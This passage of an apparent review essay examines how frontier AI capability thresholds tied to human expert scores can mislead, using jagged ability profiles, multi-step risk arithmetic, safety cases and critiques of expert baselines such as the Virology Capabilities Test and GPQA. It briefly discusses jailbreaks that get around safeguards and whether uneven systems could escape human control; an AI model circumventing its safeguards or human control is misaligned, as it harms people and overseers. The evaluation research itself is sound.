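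*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models' answers on ability tests can preserve much of the human ordering of questions by difficulty, but in one case the estimated difficulties had a typical error of 1.90 on questions whose difficulty ranged only from −2 to 2. Some of that error may have arisen because the models were more able than the human candidates. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU contains 1,763 law questions and only 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law could therefore raise a model's overall score substantially, but few people would say it had made the model more intelligent in general.

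Human exams also leave out things that almost every human candidate can do. Sühr and colleagues worry that reports of AI passing the bar exam encourage misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. The episode does not show that the lawyers had relied on exam results. But bar examiners have little reason to test whether candidates will invent precedents, since very few people who know enough law to pass would do so, whereas a model that passes may still invent them.

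### Failures that hide an ability

A bad score can also be misleading, by making a model look less capable than it is. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Babies, for example, drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. They still seem to know something about gravity, because they stare for longer when researchers show them an object floating without support, as if surprised.

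Firestone wants "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for the different constraints on people and machines. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. For example, image-recognition systems that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled abstract patterns as objects such as a crossword puzzle. These labels seemed absurd, but people given a similar restriction agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

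Fair test conditions do not always remove the gap between people and models. Nine older image-recognition networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The people and the networks had the same two possible answers, and limits on human eyesight could not explain why people did better. Firestone concluded that the networks really lacked the ability.

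Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend this reasoning to language models. They use "anthropocentric bias" to mean, roughly, judging models by human standards without good reason. One form is assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability. They describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

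The required answer format can also hide a model's ability. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that cannot answer in the format of a test may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to different continuations. A limit on computation can hide an ability too, because some models solve a problem only after generating a longer chain of reasoning.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether an obstacle in a test is irrelevant to the ability being measured. Models did well on analogy puzzles with letters, but their scores fell when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and his colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a programming tool. This disagreement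 matters a great deal for a theory of reasoning, but the practical question for a safety threshold is whether a determined user could remove the obstacle. Anyone can give a model a programming tool, so an evaluator who withholds one may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model.

Evaluators can also underestimate a model by overestimating people. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) calls this "anthropofabulation", or scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. In some comparisons with chimpanzees, researchers tested children on a familiar adult's lap and the apes with strangers behind plexiglass, then attributed the difference in results to a difference in cognition. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a similar double standard, in which critics expect near-perfect accuracy from a model but excuse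 human mistakes. Experts averaged 38.4% on the laboratory test BioLP-Bench, so a model that scored 40% would look harmless only to someone who assumed that experts get nearly everything right.

Millière and Rathkopf are equally wary of success for the wrong reasons. A system that stores a table of sums will answer those sums correctly and fail on new ones, so it cannot really add. But they think it would be a mistake to dismiss a system that adds by a general method just because the method is unlike any human one.

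To investigate why the model scored 88% on the hard clock item and 50% on the easy one, an evaluator could repeat the easy item with better instructions, another answer format and suitable tools. If the score rises to nearly 100%, the original setup kept the model from showing its ability, and θ = 4 fits. She could also write new versions of the hard item that the model cannot have seen. If the score drops to about 2%, as θ = −2 predicts, the model had probably memorised the answer. If neither score changes, the model's profile is jagged, and the evaluator should report the two results separately.

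### Whether prediction is enough

A defender of human-indexed thresholds can reply that a threshold is only a signal to act. It needs predictive validity, meaning that test scores predict the outcome people care about. If models that pass a biology exam usually give dangerous help, a developer can use the exam as a warning without knowing whether it measures the same thing in models and biologists.

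Sühr and colleagues discuss Moritz Hardt's related defence of benchmarks. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. This supports using benchmarks to decide which of two models is better. But a threshold depends on the absolute score, which did change. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, a condition that a comparison with people cannot meet.

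For the reply to work, someone would have to show that exam scores predict the outcome across models. The clock authority could give models with a wide range of exam scores to separate groups of beginners and see whether the groups with higher-scoring models repair more clocks. Finding the same pattern among human clockmakers would not be evidence that it holds for models. The authority would also need to know how often a model just below the cut-off is very helpful to beginners, because such a model would be dangerous but have no safeguards. The relationship would also have to hold for later models, including any trained to do well on the exam.

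The outcome must also be independent of the test. Contreras found that the questionnaire's scores for how responsive models were to users correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who had used only the AI judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked fairly well.

Researchers rarely have enough models to get a precise answer. Even with 25 models, Contreras's best result was a correlation of 0.40 for wordiness, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Far fewer models are near the frontier at any one time, and nobody can ethically measure how many real weapons those models help build. Researchers therefore have to use harmless substitute tasks, and need evidence that success on those tasks predicts success on the dangerous ones.

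If researchers did all this, they would choose the cut-off from data about models. The score that best separated dangerous models from safe ones might be well above or well below the expert average. Predictive validity can therefore justify using a human exam, but not setting the threshold at "expert level". Uplift thresholds are different, because what people achieve with the model is the outcome itself.

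## Risk reasoning: what an uneven profile does to the step from skill to danger

Even a perfectly valid exam measures only skill. To decide whether a model is dangerous, a developer also has to work out what harm the model could do by itself or people could do with it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a model's capabilities an "imperfect proxy for risk", because harm also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. An uneven profile adds to the difficulty, because a model that scores as well as an expert may be unable to complete a dangerous project, and one that scores much lower may still give a beginner all the help they need.

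### Every step, or any one of them

Some projects succeed only if every step succeeds. Others offer several routes to the same end, and one is enough. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, borrow the arithmetic for both cases from older safety-critical industries. If p₁ to pₖ are the chances of success at k independent steps, and the project needs all of them, then:

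P(all) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If any one of k independent routes is enough, then:

P(any) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

A real project usually combines required steps with alternative ways to complete them. In the cyberattack example, an intruder has to get into a system and then run malicious code there, but can get in either by deceiving someone or by exploiting a software flaw.

For a given average, a perfectly even profile has the best chance when every step must succeed and the worst chance when one success is enough. For example, a candidate with a 0.2 chance of success on each of five routes succeeds on at least one 67% of the time. A candidate with a 0.96 chance on one route and 0.01 on the other four has the same average but succeeds on at least one 96% of the time. If all five had to succeed, the even candidate would manage it about three times in ten thousand, and the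 uneven one about once in a hundred million.

An evaluator needs to know how a model's abilities combine before deciding whether to look at its best or worst performance. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, suggests that the best performance matters more when one success is enough, as in a search for a mathematical proof that anyone can check easily, and that the worst matters more when a single failure can be terrible, as when a chatbot brings on psychosis in a user. Causing that harm requires no expert skill, so a threshold based on outscoring experts would not detect it.

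### A repair in five steps

In the clock authority's problem, suppose that a repair has five independent steps and that all of them must succeed. A professional clockmaker succeeds at each step 80% of the time. The model succeeds 99% of the time at each of the first four steps, which involve diagnosis and planning, but only 5% of the time at the fifth, which is checking the reassembled clock for mistakes. A beginner, who can look at the clock from all sides, succeeds at the fifth step 60% of the time but at each of the others only 30% of the time.

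| Who does the repair | Steps 1–4, each | Step 5 | Average | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockmaker | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 33% |
| Model alone | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 5% |
| Beginner alone | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.5% |
| Beginner with the model | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 58% |

The model and the clockmaker have the same average score. If the authority interpreted that score the same way for both, it would expect the model to complete a third of its repairs. That estimate is about seven times too high for the model alone and far too low for the model working with a beginner. To raise the completion rate this much, the beginner needs only some skill at the step where the model has almost none.

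In the last row, the human or the AI does each step, whichever is better at it. Coey uses the same rule in a simple model of economic output. He takes the better of the human's and the AI's performance on each task and multiplies these together. He concludes that large gains can arrive well before the AI's weakest ability reaches human level. The same reasoning applies to harmful projects.

### Handovers, shared causes and second attempts

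The 58% figure assumes that the beginner can take over exactly one step. Coey points out that some messy jobs can be divided only into bundles of steps. If the fourth and fifth steps of the repair were inseparable, the beginner would do better to take both (0.3 × 0.6 = 18%) than to leave both to the model (5%), and the overall chance of success for the beginner and model together would drop to 17%.

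Handovers also take effort. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models firms that divide a sequence of steps between workers and AI. In the model, the gains depend on how many steps are suited to AI and whether those steps are next to each other. A firm may do best by giving AI a step that people do better, because the steps around it are automated. A beginner who left the fifth clock step to AI to avoid the handovers would be back at 5%.

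Steps often succeed or fail together because they share a cause, such as the skill of the person doing them. Suppose that half of all clockmakers succeed at each step 95% of the time and the other half 65%. The average is still 80%, but now 44% of repairs succeed instead of 33%. If success at one step guaranteed success at all the others, 80% of repairs would succeed. The model alone would gain almost nothing from such dependence, because a project can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely necessary step. For the same reason, the beginner with the model can't succeed more than 60% of the time. If the steps were dependent enough, the clockmaker would therefore succeed more often than the beginner with the model.

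Murray and colleagues handle part of this problem by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities is valid even when the steps depend on one another. Benchmark scores aren't conditional in this way, because a benchmark usually tests each skill from a fresh start. A model that writes a good repair plan from a correct diagnosis may do much worse when it works from its own slightly wrong diagnosis.

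In theory, repeated attempts help the model working alone. With a 4.8% chance each time, it would need about 14 attempts at the whole repair to have an even chance of one success. But this assumes that the attempts are independent. A 5% success rate on the fifth step could also mean that the model always succeeds on one kind of clock in twenty and never on the rest. Retrying on a clock it can't repair would then be useless, though someone with a large collection could still expect to get a few repaired. Retrying also works only if there is a way to tell that an attempt has failed, and if the failure doesn't ruin the clock or alert the authority.

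### Users who do not get or recognise good help

People differ in how well they use a model. If the beginner's clumsy questions reduce the model's success on each of its four good steps from 0.99 to 0.8, the pair completes 25% of repairs. The beginner might also fail to notice where the model is weak. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a model excel at one task may overestimate it at others and trust it too much. If the beginner asks the right questions but accepts the model's judgement on the fifth step half the time, the pair would complete 31% of repairs. With both problems, it would complete 13%.

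Some users may give up on the model altogether. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with planks between them that sag more over longer gaps. If a bridge has four gaps of one metre and one of 16 metres, the average gap is only four metres, but the long gap makes up 80% of the bridge's length, so a person at a random point is probably over it. A benchmark that reports the average therefore makes the model look more reliable than it seems to its users, who may sensibly refuse to use it if they cannot see where it is weak. The paper discusses remedies such as showing users how uncertain the model is. This would help honest users, but it would also show an attacker which step not to leave to the model.

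Even a 13% success rate is about 27 times the beginner's rate without the model, and there may be many more beginners than experts. If 100 clockmakers and 10,000 beginners each attempted one repair, the clockmakers would complete about 33. The beginners would complete about 50 without the model and 1,300 with it, although each beginner would still be much less likely to succeed than a clockmaker.

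A risk estimate needs more than the chance that one attempt succeeds. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) combine that chance with the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes and the damage from a success. They estimated that the AI systems of the time increased the total risk in seven of their nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, and AI help did not consistently favour either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, many of which came from language models playing the part of security experts. Their method also omits the possibility that more people may try once success becomes more likely, which would increase the risk further.

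### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

Developers often need to argue that a model is not dangerous. They can do so in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. The simplest kind is an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of arguing that a system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds.

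*Safety Cases* (2024) describes the usual structure of the argument. A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm, lists strategies that would lead to an unacceptable outcome. It then designs proxy tasks, practical tests chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. If the model fails the tasks even after training on them, the developer concludes that it cannot carry out the strategies.

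For the model alone, failure at one necessary step can be enough to support that conclusion. But if people will be using the model, the developer must also show that they can neither do the step themselves nor obtain it elsewhere. Suppose a weaker model scores 0.99 on three of a clock repair's five steps and 0.05 on the other two, and a beginner can do each of those two 60% of the time. The model's average is 0.61, well below the clockmaker's 0.80, and by itself it almost never completes a repair. Yet the beginner with this model completes 35% of repairs, slightly more than the clockmaker, so an authority would be wrong to declare the model safe because it is below expert level.

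Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) take more account of users in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They ask whether a model could raise someone with no technical expertise to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. They suggest testing at least the "easiest" scenarios, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the model cannot enable these, they consider it unlikely that another area is of high concern.

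This inference, like Anthropic's old shortcut for ruling out its research thresholds, is more reliable when applied to people than to models. A model with uneven abilities may fail the simple case because of one odd weakness and still be useful in a harder case that doesn't involve that weakness. Like METR's margin below expert scores, the conservative thresholds that Goemans and colleagues recommend give little protection against an ability the evaluator never tested. Some of their other suggestions are more useful, including experiments in which people work with the model and automated tests in which an evaluator gives it hints. If the evaluator supplies the step the model fails, they can find out whether it can do the rest.

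Murray and colleagues similarly assume that a model that succeeds at a hard task will also succeed at all the easier ones, and they choose benchmarks whose tasks they can rank by difficulty. They ask experts what an attacker could do with a model whose hardest achievable task is a given one, and encourage them to infer the model's broader abilities from that task. If checking a reassembled clock ranks as easy, this procedure credits the five-step model with a skill it lacks. Murray and colleagues present the assumption as a simplification that later work could relax. For benchmarks without a natural measure of difficulty, they use a language model to rank the tasks. Such a ranking might suit models better than one based on people, but it would still miss the peculiarities of a particular system.

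It is harder to conclude that a model is dangerous when the harm requires many steps, because an expert-level score on one step shows only that this step is no longer an obstacle. When one ability is enough to cause the harm, the same score could be sufficient reason to act.

### Narrow strengths and the general floor

Morris and colleagues link the shape of a model's ability profile to the kind of risk it brings. One danger is what they call the "Golem Problem," in which a system has superhuman ability in a narrow area but lacks the common sense to use it safely. Such a system might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, which raises the risk of accidents and misuse.

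On the other hand, Morris and colleagues argue that weaknesses may limit what an uneven system can do on its own. Planning a complicated attack requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a system strong in only one of them would still depend on people for the others. They think this arguably makes it less likely to escape human control than a system with more even abilities. They also suggest that being very weak in some basic ability, such as memory or planning, would limit a model's effect on society even if it were excellent at mathematics.

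The five-step example supports the claim about autonomy, but it also shows that the protection disappears when people willingly fill the gaps. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, expects such combinations of humans and AI to remain important for quite a long time if AI stays jagged, because people can make up for its weaknesses. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a model that is excellent at coding could speed up AI research without having good research ideas. The gain would depend on whether coding had been the bottleneck.

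Some weaknesses make a model more dangerous. Coey worries about a system that explains weapons well but judges people's intentions badly. Morris and colleagues mention a model with strong cyberattack skills and little resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Such a weakness would lower the model's average score but raise the risk. Their jaggedness index would not capture this risk either, since it measures only how widely the scores are spread.

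Morris and colleagues also want developers to track the general floor, the level a model reaches across all tested abilities. They argue that a rising floor is an early sign of new spikes, because specialised abilities can develop more easily on a broad base. Coey, by contrast, calls worst-case performance a "lagging indicator" and thinks relying on it is closer to the opposite of caution, because by the time a very jagged model matches people at its worst task, it will be far beyond them at most others.

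These views are compatible, because a developer can treat a rise in the floor as a warning without waiting for the floor to reach human level. In the clock example, raising the model's fifth-step score from 0.05 to 0.6 would increase its own success rate from 5% to 58% but leave the pair's unchanged. The floor is therefore a good guide to what the model can do alone, but not to what a beginner can do with it. Morris and colleagues present no data on whether the floor also predicts new spikes, and they call for research on how measures of jaggedness relate to real-world risks. Researchers could test this by following several generations of models to see whether the floor rises before or after new spikes appear.

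### "Human-level" as a proxy

Critics of human comparisons can object that risk depends on whether a system has the particular abilities that a harm requires, not on whether it is "human-level", and that a failure to match people at something else is no reassurance. Go programs, for instance, beat the world's best players while still having a blind spot that much weaker players could exploit once they knew about it. Anyone who had studied only human players would have thought it impossible to play that well with such a weakness.

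This objection also casts doubt on the list of steps in a risk estimate, because the list is usually based on how people do the work. A model may be able to succeed by a route that avoids the step it is weak at. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a full calculation would include a "leak" term, an allowance for routes to success that nobody has modelled, but they set it to zero for simplicity. Their choice of scenarios also favours attacks that have been common in the past. Goemans and colleagues leave new kinds of cyberattack to monitoring after release, since a developer cannot test for attacks that nobody has foreseen, but they warn that harm might come faster than the monitors could respond.

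Even a crude proxy for risk can serve as a warning, as long as it triggers too early rather than too late. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar use of training compute, the measure behind the EU AI Act's threshold. They consider it a very imperfect proxy, but good enough as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny and some precautionary measures. They also warn that developers who consider only whether a capability could cause great harm, and ignore how likely that is, may set thresholds that are too restrictive.

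This defence works only where the proxy errs early. "Expert-level on average" errs early for a model that has to complete a long project alone, but it can err late for a model that works with people, or when a single ability is enough.

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the path from capabilities to harm, and set the capability threshold where the risk would become too high. Suppose that the clock authority will tolerate at most a 10% chance that a beginner with the model completes a repair. The beginner does the fifth step 60% of the time, so the model's success rate q on each of the other four must satisfy:

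q⁴ × 0.6 ≤ 0.1

This gives a limit of about 0.64. If the authority waited until the model reached the clockmaker's 0.80 on those steps, a beginner would already have a 25% chance.

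## Reviews of human baselines: who the experts are and how they are tested

The clock examples assumed that a clockmaker succeeds at each step 80% of the time. A real authority would have to measure that rate, and if its threshold refers to clockmakers, an error in this human baseline matters as much as an error in testing the model.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, examined 115 human baselines from evaluations of large general-purpose models. They reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation, compiled a checklist of recommendations for designing, running and reporting baselines, and assessed the 115 baselines against it. They consider human baselines vital for interpreting AI results, but concluded that existing ones are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people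 and models reliably. This undermines many claims that a model is "super-human".

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, which Wei co-wrote, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) list the main faults the review found. Samples were small or made up of whoever was available, people and models answered different sets of questions, and reports gave no measure of uncertainty. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite the review for another fault: developers describe a model as above the human average without defining how expert the humans were.

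### What each fault does to a claim of superhuman performance

Suppose that five clockmakers sit the authority's exam and average 40%, with a standard deviation s of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all such clockmakers is:

average ± t × s / √n

Here n is the number of people tested, and t is a factor from statistical tables, about 2.8 for five people and 2.0 for fifty. With five clockmakers the interval runs from 21% to 59%, so a model that scores 50% could be better or worse than the average clockmaker. With fifty it runs from 36% to 44%, so the model is very probably better than average. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the two averages. Even with fifty clockmakers, it would be wrong to call the model "superhuman", because about a quarter of clockmakers would still beat it if their scores follow a bell curve.

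*HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well models can predict an individual's beliefs, sets a good example of caution about uncertainty. Its human ceiling comes from 13 people who answered again after two weeks. The paper claims a gap between models and humans on one task, where the highest of the models' intervals ended at 72.7 and the human interval began at 80.9, but not on the other, where the intervals overlapped.

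The choice of people matters as much as their number. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to test people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and crowdworkers. *Think Fast* (2026) recruited through its researchers' professional networks and collected 733 problem attempts. It does not report how many people took part, because its two sets of records shared no identifier. People recruited this way probably do better than the general public on technical problems, so a model could score below them and still outperform most adults. By contrast, a model could easily beat crowdworkers on a specialist exam without coming close to a specialist's score.

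*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed upper secondary education. Such a sample would suit a claim about people in general but would be no use for Anthropic's upper weapons threshold, which refers to one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The same paper recommends giving people and models the same instructions, answer format and tools, since a difference in any of these can look like a difference in ability. But giving people the same tools can change what the baseline measures. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task with the option of using a programming assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and compared their results with agents built by Opus 4.8 alone. The model trailed the better of the two people on most tasks. This is evidence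 that a person using the model can still do better than the model alone, but it doesn't show what people can do without the model. A model that beat this baseline would therefore have done more than reach "human level".

Evaluators who work hard to get the best performance from a model should try to do the same for people. If an expert is tired, badly paid or short of time, the comparison exaggerates the model's lead. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, took unusual care with its experts. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, which makes it higher than an average would be. If two experts each have an independent 40% chance of success, at least one succeeds 64% of the time.

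### The Virology Capabilities Test

The expert baseline for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has been especially prominent in biosecurity. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included a version of the VCT in reports they published on new models in spring 2025.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation, which works on pandemic prevention, developed the test to measure how well a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Sixty-eight virologists contributed over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. They needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had just under six on average. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions in a double-blind process, and SecureBio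 then removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. After these steps, 322 questions remained, 221 of them with an image.

For the baseline, each virologist answered a subset of questions matched to their declared expertise. This should favour the experts, because it spares them questions about methods they rarely use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports the test conditions for experts on biology benchmarks in this format. These experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

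The virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's own subset, and o3 did better than 94% of them. That figure applies to virologists in general only if those who took the test were typical. It also does not measure o3's accuracy, which was below 50%. By the same method, the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, though SecureBio established this only about a year later.

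Scores this low don't mean that virologists are bad at virology. Each question lists four to ten statements, and candidates get credit only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get a question with seven statements right this often:

0.8⁷ ≈ 21%

Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time would get all seven right about 21% of the time (0.80⁷). At 89% accuracy, this rises to about 44% (0.89⁷). These figures are close to the actual scores of the virologists and o3. If the judgments are roughly independent, o3 scored twice as high because it was about nine percentage points better at judging single statements. That difference could still matter a great deal in a laboratory, where one wrong belief may ruin an experiment.

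The answer format has also caused confusion. OpenAI's report on o3 gave scores from an easier version of the test, with one correct answer per question and slightly different questions. On that version, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested them in its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who compared OpenAI's 59% with the virologists' 22.1% would have overestimated o3's lead by about 15 points and missed its improvement over o1.

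Choosing difficult questions also lowers the expert average, and can give the model a lead it would not have on the full pool. Suppose that half of the questions in a pool are routine and half are difficult. Experts get 80% of the routine questions and 20% of the difficult ones right, while a model gets 50% of each right. On the full pool, they tie at 50%. If the test's makers keep only the difficult half, the model leads by 50% to 20%.

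The effect on the VCT is probably weaker than in this example, because SecureBio selected questions based on what non-experts could find online, not on what experts got wrong. Measuring the effect would require expert and model scores on the rejected questions. But SecureBio says the test covers the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance, so the 22.1% is a score on unusually awkward problems, not an estimate of the share of everyday laboratory problems a virologist can solve.

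SecureBio explains the result differently. The answer to each question is the consensus of a few virologists, and individual virologists were worse than expected at identifying it. Models may be good at this because they have learned from the writing of many specialists. If so, the test compares one virologist with something like the combined knowledge of many. In a real laboratory, the virologist would ask colleagues. Forbidding this makes some sense for a weapons threshold, though, because an attacker may have no colleagues to ask.

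Models have since moved further ahead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the 107 text-only questions of a revised VCT. Experts had scored 21.1% on these questions. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%. On 107 questions, two equally good candidates would rarely differ by more than about 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these models' leads of over 30 points.

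Among closed models, TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT) lists Grok-4.1 Thinking at 61%, but describes the test as multiple-choice, so that score may come from the easier format. SecureBio later found that an unreleased model surpassed every other model it had tested on the VCT.

Refusals can make such scores misleadingly low. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of questions on two related biology tests but did very well on those they answered. The Beam report counts a refusal on the VCT as a wrong answer. A model could therefore score below the experts because of its safeguards and still give expert help to someone who gets around them.

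### Four expert scores for one science exam

The *International AI Safety Report* compares models with experts on "Diamond", the harder subset of GPQA. GPQA has several expert baselines. The full benchmark has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were studying for PhDs in the relevant fields scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes found later. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, although they had full web access and spent over half an hour on average.

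Diamond contains the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. For *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer them, and they scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. LabIndex, an unofficial index of benchmarks, lists an expert score of 81.3% for Diamond.

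The selection rule for Diamond tends to raise expert scores. Suppose that experts have an 85% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 45% chance on the other half, for an average of 65%. Two independent experts will both be right on about 72% of the first half and 20% of the second. If the test's makers keep only the questions that both experts answered correctly, those two will have a perfect score, and a third expert would average about 76%. Diamond's two validators would likewise score 100% on it, so the 81.3% figure must come from a looser definition of a correct answer or from additional answers.

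OpenAI's experts did not help choose the questions, so their score is probably a better guide to how other people with PhDs would do. But OpenAI recruited them itself and had a commercial interest in showing that its model could beat them.

When models "passed experts" depends on which expert figure one uses. In the scores listed by CodeSOTA's *GPQA*, the best model just before o1 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 59.4%, below all four expert figures. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that o1 had scored 78%, above three of the four. Steel.dev lists o3, released in April 2025, at 83.4%, above all four.

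| Human score | Who answered | Questions | A model that passed it, by Diamond score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Skilled non-experts with web access | All 448 | GPT-4, at the benchmark's release (39%) |
| 65% | Experts with PhDs or studying for them | All 448 | o1, September 2024 (78%) |
| Just under 70% | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | o1, September 2024 (78%) |
| 74% | The experts in the second row, after discounting errors | All 448 | o1, September 2024 (78%) |
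| 81.3% | Experts, according to LabIndex | Diamond | o3, April 2025 (83.4%) |

The choice of expert baseline therefore changes the date by up to seven months. Anyone who uses the 65% or 74% figure is also comparing people's scores on the full benchmark with models' scores on a subset, a fault that Wei and colleagues' review identified. OpenAI cautioned that its result did not mean o1 was more capable overall than a person with a PhD.

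Models now score well above all of these figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* on 1 September 2026 with 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. A candidate who knew the answer to every valid question and guessed on the rest would average 94%, so scoring above that may reflect only luck or familiarity with the answer key.

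Experts may also be wrong where models disagree with them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of 165 GPQA questions on which stronger models tended to agree on an answer that the answer key marks as wrong. The models may have chosen a deliberately tempting wrong option, or the key may be mistaken, and only a specialist could tell which. SecureBio saw a few such disagreements on the VCT and asks how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

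### What the STREAM standard asks developers to report

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to help outsiders judge evidence of this kind, in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM is a standard for model reports, the documents in which developers describe their safety tests of a new model. The first version has 28 criteria and applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer who runs a poor test can still meet all of them by describing it honestly and completely.

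STREAM asks a developer that compares its model with people to describe who those people were and how it recruited them. The developer should also report their scores, how their test differed from the model's, and how the testers elicited their performance. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another comparison. All of this must be in the model report itself, even if the benchmark's original paper already contains it. Developers can withhold sensitive details if they share them with an independent body that confirms this in the report.

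STREAM also asks which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether the developer decided this before running the test. In one of its sample answers, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to more tests.

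Reed and colleagues, who all helped write the standard, applied it to the three company reports from spring 2025, which predate it. For eight of the 23 criteria in their summary, at least one report complied fully, and for another eight, at least one complied partly. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how the testers elicited the model's performance, and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusions.

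Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the expert scores on the VCT. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the report's results on six tests, and found the model ahead of the experts on three and plausibly level with them on the others. They acknowledge that their VCT comparison was not fully matched, since it used the model's score in the single-answer format and the experts' score in the harder format.

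The Beam report suggests that some of these gaps remained in 2026. It explains its scoring rule and model settings, reports three runs per question, and gives an expert score for the VCT. It does not say how many virologists produced that score, how SecureBio recruited them or how long they had. For a related test on human pathogens, it reports only that 31% is above the median expert's score, without giving that score. One report from one developer cannot show whether the industry has improved.

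### Whether rigorous baselines cost too much

Developers can object that models change too quickly for careful studies of people. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies often test models under intense time pressure, and they cite Lennart Justen's 2025 comparison of models on eight biology benchmarks as evidence that AI is developing rapidly. Anthropic's laboratory trial had this problem, since more powerful models had arrived by the time it ended.

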